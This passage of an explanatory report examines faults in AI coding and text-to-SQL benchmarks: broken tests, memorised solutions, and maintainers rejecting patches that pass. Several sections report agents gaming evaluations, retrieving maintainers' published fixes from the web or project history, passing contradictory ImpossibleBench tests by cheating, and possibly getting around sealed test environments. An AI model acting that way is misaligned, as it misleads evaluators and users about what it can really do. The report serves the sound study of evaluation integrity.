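In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of these tasks too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty, based on their descriptions, their tests and models' attempts. Those tasks then went through two reviews. In one, agents built on OpenAI's Codex explored the project's code, ran the tests and studied how models had failed, repeating this several times for each task. A researcher then read the agents' summaries and decided whether the task was broken. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, forming a judgment from the description, the tests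 and the reference patch before they looked at the filter's analysis. The researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises this as about 30%.

It sorted the faults into four types: overly strict tests, underspecified descriptions, low-coverage tests and misleading descriptions. Low-coverage tests check so little that an incomplete solution can pass. Misleading descriptions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

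The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading description from the OpenLibrary project. The description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the description fails.

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent review for 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the true share of broken tasks could be above 30%. It could also be lower, because the engineers knew, or could easily guess, that every task they reviewed was already under suspicion.

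### A score of 80.3% with 30% of the tasks broken

Over eight months, the best score on these 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If the broken tasks were impossible to pass, no model could have scored much above 70%. Even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%.

Low-coverage tests make tasks easier, which explains some of this but not all of it. By the engineers' figures, 65.9% of the tasks are sound and 9.4% have low coverage as their main fault. A model that passed all of these would score 75.3%, so at least 5 points of the 80.3% would have to come from tasks with unfair tests or bad descriptions. By the agent review's figures, the minimum is 3.6 points.

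A model may therefore still pass a broken task. If it has learned a project's conventions, it may often guess the name or message that an overly strict test requires. The answer may also have been in its training data, or the model may have found it while working on the task.

Dividing the score by 0.7 wouldn't correct it, since the result would be 115%. The more practical problem is that much of the difference between two leading models may be luck in guessing what the maintainers did. A model at 80% fails about 144 tasks, fewer than the 200 to 249 that the reviewers judged broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro five months after making it. It didn't name a replacement, but called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

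Tasks written from scratch can also be underspecified. *TestJack* (2026) examined DeepSWE, whose creators wrote and reviewed the task descriptions themselves, and found 29 of its 113 tasks (25.7%) underspecified. It counted a requirement as ambiguous if the description didn't state it and most of the models that passed the task had skipped it. Such an ambiguity doesn't always cause a model to fail. In one task, the official tests check only a case in which both readings give the same result.

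### The reply from the benchmark's makers

Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, responded in October 2026 with a new version. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report repairing 391 of the 731 tasks and removing 89, which leaves 642. Language models again did the first screening, and 23 engineers then spent 404 hours checking every task flagged in the last round of screening. The engineers rejected a fair number of the complaints, and 45 tasks stayed unchanged because the alleged fault wasn't there.

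The engineers' rule was that if a hidden test checks a behaviour that the reference patch adds, the description must state that behaviour, but not how the reference implements it. In a task from *vuls*, a security scanner, the description instructed agents to fall back on the name of an application's folder. Two agent set-ups did so and reported `Sample.app`. The test requires `Sample`, because the reference patch removes the ending, so the engineers added this detail to the description. When a test depended on how the maintainers had written their code, stating the requirement would have given away the solution, so the engineers dropped the task. They also dropped a task whose description specified one type of input while the test supplied another.

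To check a rewritten description, the team gave it to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch. They kept the change only if this engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. That is good evidence that a person can solve the task from its text, which OpenAI's audits didn't test directly.

Of the 480 tasks (66%) that were changed or removed, 223 had specific changes only to grading files, such as the script that runs the tests. Including them makes the total look much worse than OpenAI's 30%. Some of these grading faults had also caused correct code to fail. For example, the grader for Go projects tested the entire code base rather than the relevant part, and sometimes ran out of memory or time.

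The estimates for SWE-Bench Pro are easier to compare side by side:

| Review | What it counted | Tasks | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | any of the four faults | 200 | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | any of the four faults | 249 | 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, two language models | tests stricter than the description | 258 | 35.3% |
| Dan and colleagues | tests requiring something unstated | 141 | 19.3% |
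| Dan and colleagues | any task-specific repair or removal | 480 | 65.7% |

The 19.3% figure is lower partly because Dan and colleagues assigned each task only one fault. Each row measures something slightly different, but every review found that unfair tests or descriptions were common.

On the new version, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks and fails four. Claude Haiku 5.5, at the bottom of the published table, solves 87.2%. Because the new descriptions also give the agent more information and 89 tasks were removed, these scores don't show that nearly all of the earlier failures were the benchmark's fault. The repairs may also suit Opus 5 better than other models, since it was one of two whose rejected patches helped the team find faulty tasks. This effect is probably small, because Claude Fable 5.1, which had no such role, scores 99.1%. To separate the leading systems, the team now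 offers a set of 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

### Wrong answers in database benchmarks

Klopfenstein and colleagues had found that some of BIRD's reference queries were wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) set out to count such errors.

They built an agent on OpenAI's o3 that takes a question and its reference query, runs small trial queries on the database and reports anything suspicious. Two researchers independently checked each reported fault, and the whole team discussed the cases where the two disagreed. They then searched for similar mistakes in other questions about the same database. In BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, 263 of 498 questions had an error (52.8%). In Spider 2.0-Snow, a successor to Spider with much larger databases, 76 of the 121 questions with public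 answers had one (62.8%).

| Type of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query doesn't do what the question asks | 77 | 37 | includes the end points of a range that should exclude them |
| Query misreads the data | 152 | 44 | treats whoever edited a post as its owner |
| Wrong knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 | treats racing drivers who finished a lap behind as not having finished |
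| Ambiguous question | 78 | 18 | "doctor's diagnosis" when two tables have a diagnosis column |

A question can have more than one error, so the columns add up to more than the totals. One Spider 2.0-Snow question asks for the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The reference query swaps the coordinates, so it searches north-western Ukraine instead.

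The K-12 question, a less obvious case, asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The question comes with the hint "Grades 1 through 12 means K-12", and the reference query sorts the schools by the column `Enrollment (K-12)` and returns the first. But the K stands for kindergarten, the year before grade 1, so the column includes children whom the question leaves out. Suppose school A has 300 pupils in grades 1 to 12 and 10 in kindergarten, while school B has 290 and 40. The right answer is A, but the reference query compares 310 with 330 and returns B.

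It is less clear how much harm this does. The system also receives the hint, and if it follows the hint, it will match the reference. A system that knows what K-12 means and tries to leave out the kindergarten children may be rejected, but only if this changes which school comes out on top. An error in a question doesn't always produce a wrong verdict, so the 52.8% is the share of flawed questions, not wrong grades. That figure also depends on how closely the auditors look. An earlier check of the same questions by SQL experts at the company Arcwise found errors in 161 of them, or 32.3%.

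To measure the effect on scores, Jin and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set and corrected all the errors they found. They changed 48 questions, mostly in the reference query. In six cases they also added data so that a wrong query would no longer return the right result by accident. They then ran 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected versions.

The corrections turned an average of 16 answers per system from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first. MAC-SQL climbed nine places, while GSR and OpenSearch-SQL each fell nine. The rankings before and after the corrections had a correlation of only 0.32. The ranking on the original 100 questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so an unrepresentative sample doesn't explain the changes in rank.

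In five of the questions that CHESS gained, the annotators had forgotten `DISTINCT` inside a `COUNT`, so the reference query counted duplicates, the same mistake as in output C. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, had made this mistake too on two of those questions and lost them after the correction. Its overall score dropped from 56% to 52%.

With 100 questions, each question is worth one percentage point, and several systems had close scores, so individual places in the new ranking are not very reliable. The large movements are harder to dismiss because every system faced the same questions before and after. But part of some gains comes from clearer wording rather than fairer grading.

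### Repairing the tests

Removing every flawed task is the simplest remedy, but it changes what a benchmark measures, because tasks with clear descriptions and unambiguous tests tend to be small. In *Longtail-SWE*, Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) therefore tried to repair tasks in 13 less common programming languages, such as Haskell and Elixir, where tasks are scarce. Only 68 of the benchmark's 202 tasks would have passed the usual filtering.

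One language model attempts each task. Others compare the attempt with the description, the tests and the reference patch, and decide whether the model or the task is at fault. If the task is at fault, another model rewrites the tests or clarifies the description. The new tests must still fail on the old code and pass with the unchanged reference patch. The cycle repeats until three different models accept the task. This took about four rounds on average, and people helped with a final review.

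The original tests for the task amoc-193 were too strict. The project required each module to have a description stored as a list of characters, Erlang's traditional text format, and the task was to make it accept a newer format too. Claude Opus 5.5 made this change in each of its three attempts, but all three patches failed because the tests also required the program to convert old-style descriptions into the new format. The repaired tests check only that old-style descriptions still work, and all three patches pass.

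In cardano-ledger-5671, by contrast, the repair made the tests stricter. The issue asked for the removal of a certain kind of declaration throughout the code base, and one of Claude's patches left five of them in place. The patch passed the original tests, which checked only a few types in one part of the code. The repaired tests cover the rest, and the patch fails on exactly the five declarations it missed.

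For 63 tasks, the team had changed the tests but not the description, so they could grade the same patches with both versions. Claude Opus 5.5's success rate was 29.1% with the old tests and 67.2% with the new ones. Claude had helped revise some of the tests, which might have favoured its own patches. But the rate for Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model that didn't help write them, also rose, from 15.2% to 31.0%. The team had found all these tasks faulty and fixed them, so the size of the increase doesn't apply to benchmarks in general.

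Other repairs expanded the description without changing the tests. A request to merge two statistical summaries grew from 68 words to 401, and the longer version specifies, among other things, which value to keep when both summaries contain the same entry. This is fairer, but it also changes the task, because the agent has fewer decisions to make.

Dobrovolskii and colleagues also tested how well people agree about such faults. Two engineers independently reviewed 65 tasks, and one found problems in 44 and the other in 41. They agreed on 40 of the 65 tasks, or 62%, when chance alone would have produced about 55%. After comparing notes, they settled 21 of the 25 disagreements by declaring the task faulty, usually because one had spotted something the other had missed. This supports OpenAI's decision to use five or six reviewers per task, and suggests that a single reviewer per task would miss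 many faults.

### Published audit trails

Since experts disagree this much, outsiders need to see their individual decisions. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, criticises OpenAI for publishing the findings of its two 2026 audits without the labels for each task. He proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, how its makers guarded against leaked solutions, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, developers would also report a score for that part. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, whose tasks outsiders cannot inspect.

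If a public list of the details that hidden tests require ended up in a future model's training data, the model could learn from it what to write. OpenAI's advice to put benchmark data behind a password would reduce that risk without keeping the labels from researchers.

When such labels are published, other researchers can use them to check their own work. OpenAI published its developers' ratings from 2024, and Aggarwal and Hu used them to measure how often their two models were right. Jin and colleagues checked their agent against Arcwise's public list of 161 faulty questions, found that it had caught 138, and added the other 23 to their own count. No one can do the same with the 82 tasks from February 2026, because OpenAI has identified only a few of them.

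## Scores earned by remembering or finding the answer

A model can pass even an overly strict test if it already knows what the maintainers wrote. In the SWE-bench Verified task django-14725, the model must add a way to stop a group of web forms from creating new database records. The tests require an option called `edit_only`, a name the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 used that name, recalling in its written reasoning that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2. The release notes for 4.1 list it. OpenAI gives this as an example from 31 tasks that it had considered almost impossible but GPT-5.2 had solved.

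The code does what the tests require, so the verdict is right. But the verdict is poor evidence of how GPT-5.2 would do on a company's own code base, which has no public release notes. Contamination means that a model's training data contains benchmark tasks or their solutions. An agent can also find a published solution while it works, if its environment allows it. Better tests can't detect either problem, because the code may be correct.

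### What models remember

OpenAI looked for contamination in all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified by using one model to probe others. GPT-5 received each task's number, description, reference patch and tests. It then had 15 turns to draw task details from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model graded every answer from "none" to "strong", according to how much it revealed about the task beyond what was in the question. For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed too much.

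The task django-11451 concerns Django's login code, which queried the database even when there was no username to look up. GPT-5 supplied the task's number and a fragment of the description, and asked for the fix from memory. GPT-5.2 named the right file and method and wrote two new lines:

```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The reference patch adds exactly these lines. The fragment mentioned a missing username but not a missing password, so the model got at least the password part from somewhere else.

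OpenAI calls this the exact reference patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines in a different place. If the method receives no username, it looks for one under another label, because some sites identify people by email address, for example. The reference patch adds the new lines after that step. GPT-5.2 put them at the top of the method, where they would lock out users of any site that relies on the other label. GPT-5.2 reproduced the wording of the fix from memory but not its position, which an agent with the file open could probably work out.

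Exact match gives credit only for reproducing the reference. Here, a near-exact match casts doubt on the score, because a model that had worked out its own fix would be unlikely to choose the same words without seeing the code. This evidence is weaker when the same text is easy to write independently, as the two lines above would be for many programmers. Gemini's answer about django-11099 is stronger evidence. Given only the task's number, Gemini produced the substance of the description, the one-character pattern that the fix replaces, its replacement and the position of the change in the file.

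The example for Claude Opus 4.5 is only weak evidence that it remembered the answer. Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library. But the reference patch deletes those lines, so they come from the old version of the file, which any agent working on the task can read.

OpenAI published examples but no count of the tasks on which each model showed strong contamination. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) give totals in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Experts revealed each task's description to a model piece by piece and checked whether its answers contained details it hadn't yet been shown. Every model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled lines of the patch or details of the tests on more than 18%. The 65% includes tasks on which a model named only the right file or function, which it could sometimes have guessed.

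In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) tested recall by giving models the code just before each place that the reference patch changes and asking them to continue it, without any description of the task. OpenAI's o3-mini reproduced at least one changed passage exactly on 11.7% of the tasks, and Claude 4 Opus did so on 31.6%. Some of those passages may be short and predictable, and the researchers didn't repeat this test on tasks too new for the models to have seen, so it's hard to tell how much of the 31.6% comes from memory.

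When a developer publishes a model's training data, researchers can search it for benchmark problems. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, cite a study, *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), that found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the training data of StarCoder, an open model. The companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data, so outside researchers can't search it in the same way.

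### Tasks from before and after training

A model can't have memorized a task written after its training cut-off, the date its training data ends. If it scores much higher on tasks from before that date than on similar later ones, contamination is a likely reason.

LiveCodeBench (2024) applied this idea to programming contests, whose problems have known publication dates. A model from DeepSeek did much worse on problems published from September 2023 onwards than on earlier ones, while the scores of OpenAI's models changed less. Most of the original problems are now older than current models, so they can no longer be used as new problems to test them.

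SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, both from 2025, regularly add recent issues from real projects. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports that leading agents were solving more than 60% of SWE-bench Verified at the time. The best combination of agent and model solved 22.96% of the new tasks from projects already in SWE-bench and 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the other projects were generally smaller and simpler.

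Contamination can't explain the whole drop from 60% to about 20%. Developers had screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tasks, so a collection without that screening would be harder even for a model that had never seen any of the tasks.

Liang and colleagues got around differences in the tests by asking the model which file needed changing instead of asking for a fix. They gave it only an issue and the name of the project. OpenAI's o3 named the right file for 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, though 27% of the issues mention the file's path or something close to it. The table leaves those issues out.

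| Source of the issues | o3 | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% | 66% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 63% | 65% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 50% | 47% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 47% | 42% |

Scores drop by about 20 points in the third row, which covers newer issues from the same 12 projects. General knowledge of the projects would help with these issues too, so the drop suggests that the scores depend partly on knowledge of the benchmark's own issues. The newer issues may also be harder to place. The first two rows differ little, especially for Claude, so there is less reason to think that the models have more knowledge of the 500 famous tasks than of the rest of SWE-bench.

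Prathifkumar and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet to name *every* file that the fix changes, again from the issue alone. The models succeeded on 63% to 65% of SWE-bench Verified, about 12% of a similar collection called BeetleBox and 8% to 19% of two sets from SWE-rebench. The fivefold difference between SWE-bench Verified and BeetleBox probably exaggerates the effect, since naming every file is harder when a fix changes several. The models named at least one of the right files for 71% to 73% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, 43% to 45% in BeetleBox and 30% to 39% in SWE-rebench.

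These comparisons all use different tasks, which may differ in difficulty. Chen, Yang and colleagues instead kept the same tasks and disguised the projects. Their software rewords the issue and renames the project's files, functions and classes, so Django's class `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also reorders the code and rewrites the part near the bug without changing what it does. The software then translates the agent's patch back and runs the usual tests.

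| Model | Tasks | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 300 Verified tasks with the clearest signs of recall | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 110 SWE-rebench tasks newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% |

Renaming accounted for most of the fall, while rewording the issue made little or no difference. Odd names might lower scores simply by making any project harder to understand, since `LedgerSuite` is a poor name for a set of database queries. The last row is meant as a check on this, and it shows that the disguise didn't lower the score on tasks the model couldn't have seen. But a score of 17.3% on 110 tasks is only 19 successes. If the disguise had reduced them by the same proportion as on SWE-bench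 Verified, the model would have lost four or five, and chance could hide a loss of that size.

The experiment also can't separate remembering a solution from knowing a project well. On one Django task, an agent found the faulty code quickly by searching for familiar names and finished in 37 steps. With the names disguised, it needed 217 steps to arrive at the same patch. A programmer who had worked on Django for years would have the same advantage, and that wouldn't be cheating. This familiarity becomes a problem when a buyer expects the same score on unfamiliar code.

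### Finding the answer while working

Sometimes the task itself contains the answer. *What's in a Benchmark?* reports that Aleithan and colleagues reviewed 251 SWE-agent patches and found that for 82 of them (32.67%), the text of the issue already contained the solution. Such tasks are realistic, because users sometimes suggest a fix when they report a bug, but solving one may take little more than copying.

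More often the answer is available elsewhere, because maintainers have already fixed the bugs in SWE-bench and its successors, and the fix is usually public. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study published by the coding-tool company Cursor in June 2026, Jain measured how often agents use these fixes. An auditing model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, one for each public task in SWE-Bench Pro, without knowing which had passed. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the known fix. In 57% of all attempts the agent had found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it had found it in the copy of the project's history that came with the task.

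Jain then removed the history and blocked the internet except for downloads of software packages. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than one point.

The score fell much less than the 63% figure might suggest. With a score of 87.1%, Opus 4.8 solved about 637 tasks, retrieving the answers to about 400 and working out the other 236 or so. In the sealed environment it solved about 534. If these included the same 236, it also solved nearly 300 of the 400 tasks whose answers it had previously looked up, so it could have worked out most of those answers itself.

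Retrieval can still distort comparisons between models. These are some of the results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of the same type that covers several programming languages:

| Model and effort setting | Open environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

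Sealing the environment cuts Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 from 15 points to 6, which removes more than half of the apparent progress between the two versions. It also moves Composer 2.5 from second place in this table to last.

Cursor sells coding tools and promotes its own private benchmark, so it has some interest in discrediting public ones, but its model had the largest fall in score on SWE-Bench Pro. The size of the falls also depends on the instructions, because agents looked for answers more often when Jain told them to keep working without stopping. Cursor also used outdated copies of the tasks. SWE-bench's maintainers had since removed the later history from theirs.

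VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE, had found Claude models reading the answers to SWE-Bench Pro tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 21.48 points lower under conditions designed to prevent this. An agent that copies the maintainers' fix also copies any details that a faulty description left out, which may partly explain why scores on SWE-Bench Pro passed 80%.

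In June 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced its version of SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its ranking of coding agents. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, the company made the same switch in its general ranking of models. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives no reason, so it is unclear whether retrieval influenced the decision.

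### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent can also pass the tests without solving the task or finding someone else's solution. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how often models do this. Its tests contradict the task descriptions, so an agent that follows the description fails, and any pass is a sign of cheating. GPT-5 passed more than half of the versions built from SWE-bench tasks, but far fewer of those built from short contest problems.

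Readers cannot use these rates to adjust ordinary benchmark scores for cheating, because the researchers designed the tasks to reveal it. An agent that cheats on an impossible task may well solve an ordinary one properly.

For that purpose, it is better to count cheating on the benchmark itself. Artificial Analysis now publishes the share of attempts that passed the tests and then received a zero for cheating. The figure includes both retrieved answers and interference with grading. The company warns against comparing it between benchmarks because each has its own checks.

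### What the remedies cost

Keeping the tasks private protects against memory and retrieval. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October that 60% of its general index is now based on private test sets or unpublished answers. But outsiders can't check private tasks. Researchers could count the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro because both were public, and there's no reason to assume that private benchmarks have fewer. Tasks also become less private with use, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company that runs it.

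SWE-Bench Pro draws its public tasks from projects whose licences restrict reuse of the code, to discourage training on them. OpenAI found less contamination there than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete reference patch. But *AgentSeal*, a check of public code collections, points out that copies of such projects spread into other people's repositories and datasets. Models can therefore still be trained on the code, though this doesn't show that any model has memorised it.

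Using new tasks lets a benchmark stay public but makes its scores harder to compare. When the tasks change every month, a score may rise only because that month's tasks were easier. The sets also tend to be small, which makes scores less precise. On the 110 tasks from March 2026, GPT-5.4-mini's score of 17.3% has a 95% interval of about ±7 points. If the tasks come from merged pull requests, their solutions are on the web from the first day, so an agent that searches can still find them even if the model hasn't memorized them.

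DeepSWE avoids this by having people write new tasks for existing projects, such as adding a feature to a small programming language, so at first there is no published solution to find. Writing these tasks takes a lot of skilled work, and the benchmark may not last. Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE in its coding index after about four months.

A sealed environment, by contrast, stops a model from looking up the answer but not from remembering it, and GPT-5.2 didn't need the internet to remember `edit_only`. Sealing makes results easier to repeat, because changes to the web can't affect them, but it also removes documentation that programmers use every day, so Jain recommends sealing only tests built from old public bugs. It's also hard to be sure that the seal is complete. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, hides the project's history and blocks GitHub in its own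 runs, but its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that more powerful models may find other ways around the test.

Evaluators who read the transcripts can let agents keep their normal tools. Artificial Analysis allows internet access on FrontierCode, a private benchmark, and gives a zero to any attempt in which the agent looked up the original fix. On Terminal-Bench, an agent may read a library's documentation but not fetch the expected output, and an unsuccessful search for the answer doesn't count against it. Three attempts at each of the 198 tasks across the two benchmarks can produce nearly 600 transcripts per agent, so language models do most of the reading. The judgments may change when Artificial Analysis switches to a newer model. Transcripts are less useful for detecting remembered answers than looked-up ones, because a model can write a remembered fix without mentioning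 where it came from.

Disguising the projects, as Chen, Yang and colleagues did, would let researchers keep using old public tasks. Anyone with the same random seed can recreate the same disguise, so the results are repeatable. But testing becomes more expensive, because DeepSeek-v4-Flash read about 3.5 times as much text per task when the projects were disguised.

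## Review by programmers and by language models

A patch can fully resolve an issue and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers because it duplicates existing code, breaks the project's conventions or changes far more files than necessary. Tests rarely detect such problems, so some researchers ask programmers to judge the code, and others use language models, which are cheaper and not subject to fatigue.

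### Maintainers review patches that passed

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of whether project maintainers would merge patches that pass SWE-bench Verified. It recruited two active maintainers from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged.

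The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood at the time of each issue. They accepted a patch or requested changes, as they would in their normal work, with two exceptions. The usual automatic checks couldn't run on such old copies, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. Nobody had told the agents to write tests, so METR also asked the maintainers not to object to missing ones, which favours the agents.

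METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from people, which matters because reviewers treat code differently when they know its source. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers whether they would accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its automatic checks. For documentation updates, 85.4% were willing if a person had written the change and 66.9% if an AI had. METR's maintainers may still have guessed the source of some patches from the style or because they recognised a fix that was already in their project.

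The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which had been good enough to merge the first time. They rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over finishing touches on which maintainers differ. METR uses the 68% as a baseline and reports each model's result as a share of it:

adjusted rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68

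If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is therefore 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, which divides the acceptance rate by 0.68, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment.

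Accounts of the study give different figures because only some adjust for noise. METR reports that, after this adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches. The trade site LeadDev reported between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, which matches the unadjusted results.

The baseline is rather uncertain. With 47 patches, a rate of 68% has a 95% interval of about ±13 points, and METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. The average gap would be about 16 points if the true baseline were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. The adjustment also assumes that a good AI patch is as likely as a good human one to get a fussy reviewer. But the maintainers were stricter with the AI patches under any plausible baseline, and the gap appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

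METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
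| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These estimates are uncertain because most SWE-bench tasks take a person a similar amount of time, and METR had to extrapolate beyond that range. The difference between the columns is large enough to take seriously, but the order of the models in the last column is unreliable.

### Why the maintainers turned patches down

For each rejection, the maintainers chose a main reason: the patch didn't resolve the issue properly, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. In the first two cases, the tests wrongly accepted the patch, and stronger tests might catch such errors. But a patch rejected for low quality may work perfectly well.

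The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that had passed without fixing the problem. Claude 4 Opus had about the same acceptance rate as 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much weaker than that of the Claude models, even though it passed the tests about as often as the best of them.

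A test score can therefore understate progress as well as overstate it. Between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the number of passing patches in the sample rose only from 60 to 63, but the code became noticeably more acceptable to maintainers.

It is much less clear whether the gap is widening. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend was in the opposite direction. METR calls this evidence weak, but the post *Are LLMs not getting better?* used the study to argue that models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five data points from a mix of flagship and mid-sized models can't support that conclusion.

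METR also doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. OpenAI makes the related point that the issues and pull requests in benchmarks of this type were made for people who would discuss them at length. Better prompts might resolve many of the complaints about style. The study covers only one benchmark and one set of agent software, and its newest model dates from September 2025.

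### One unfair rejection in 27 issues

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. It checked this assumption using the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. Only one issue (3.7%) had a patch that the tests rejected but the maintainers considered valid.

This seems hard to reconcile with the expert audits, in which OpenAI's engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 hard tasks. It looks closer to the estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that 5% to 10% of all the tasks were flawed. But the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers found flawed alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so if the engineers were right, Epoch AI's estimate was too low.

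Part of the explanation is how each group chose its tasks. OpenAI looked at tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve reliably, and such tasks are more likely to have unfair tests. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, and weren't a random sample. The one-in-27 figure also comes from a very small sample, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.1% to 19%.

The two groups also judged different things. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests *could* reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would merge particular patches. A patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong, or it may be correct but too untidy to accept. If unfair tests had failed a correct patch on 4 of the 27 issues, and the maintainers had accepted those patches as often as passing ones (about 40% of the time), they would have accepted one or two, which is consistent with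 the one they did accept.

So the 3.7% supports METR's decision to ignore such cases when estimating how much code maintainers would merge, but it doesn't show that the tests rarely reject working code.

### The smaller study from 2025

An earlier study by METR (2025) used larger tasks and a higher standard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two big, mature projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool hypothesis. The original fixes took maintainers 1.3 hours on average and changed more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 lines in the later study. The agent passed the maintainers' hidden tests 38% of the time, with a 95% interval of ±19 points.

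METR's staff then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 issues. They judged that none could be merged as it was, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 patches) | Passed the tests (4 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
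| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

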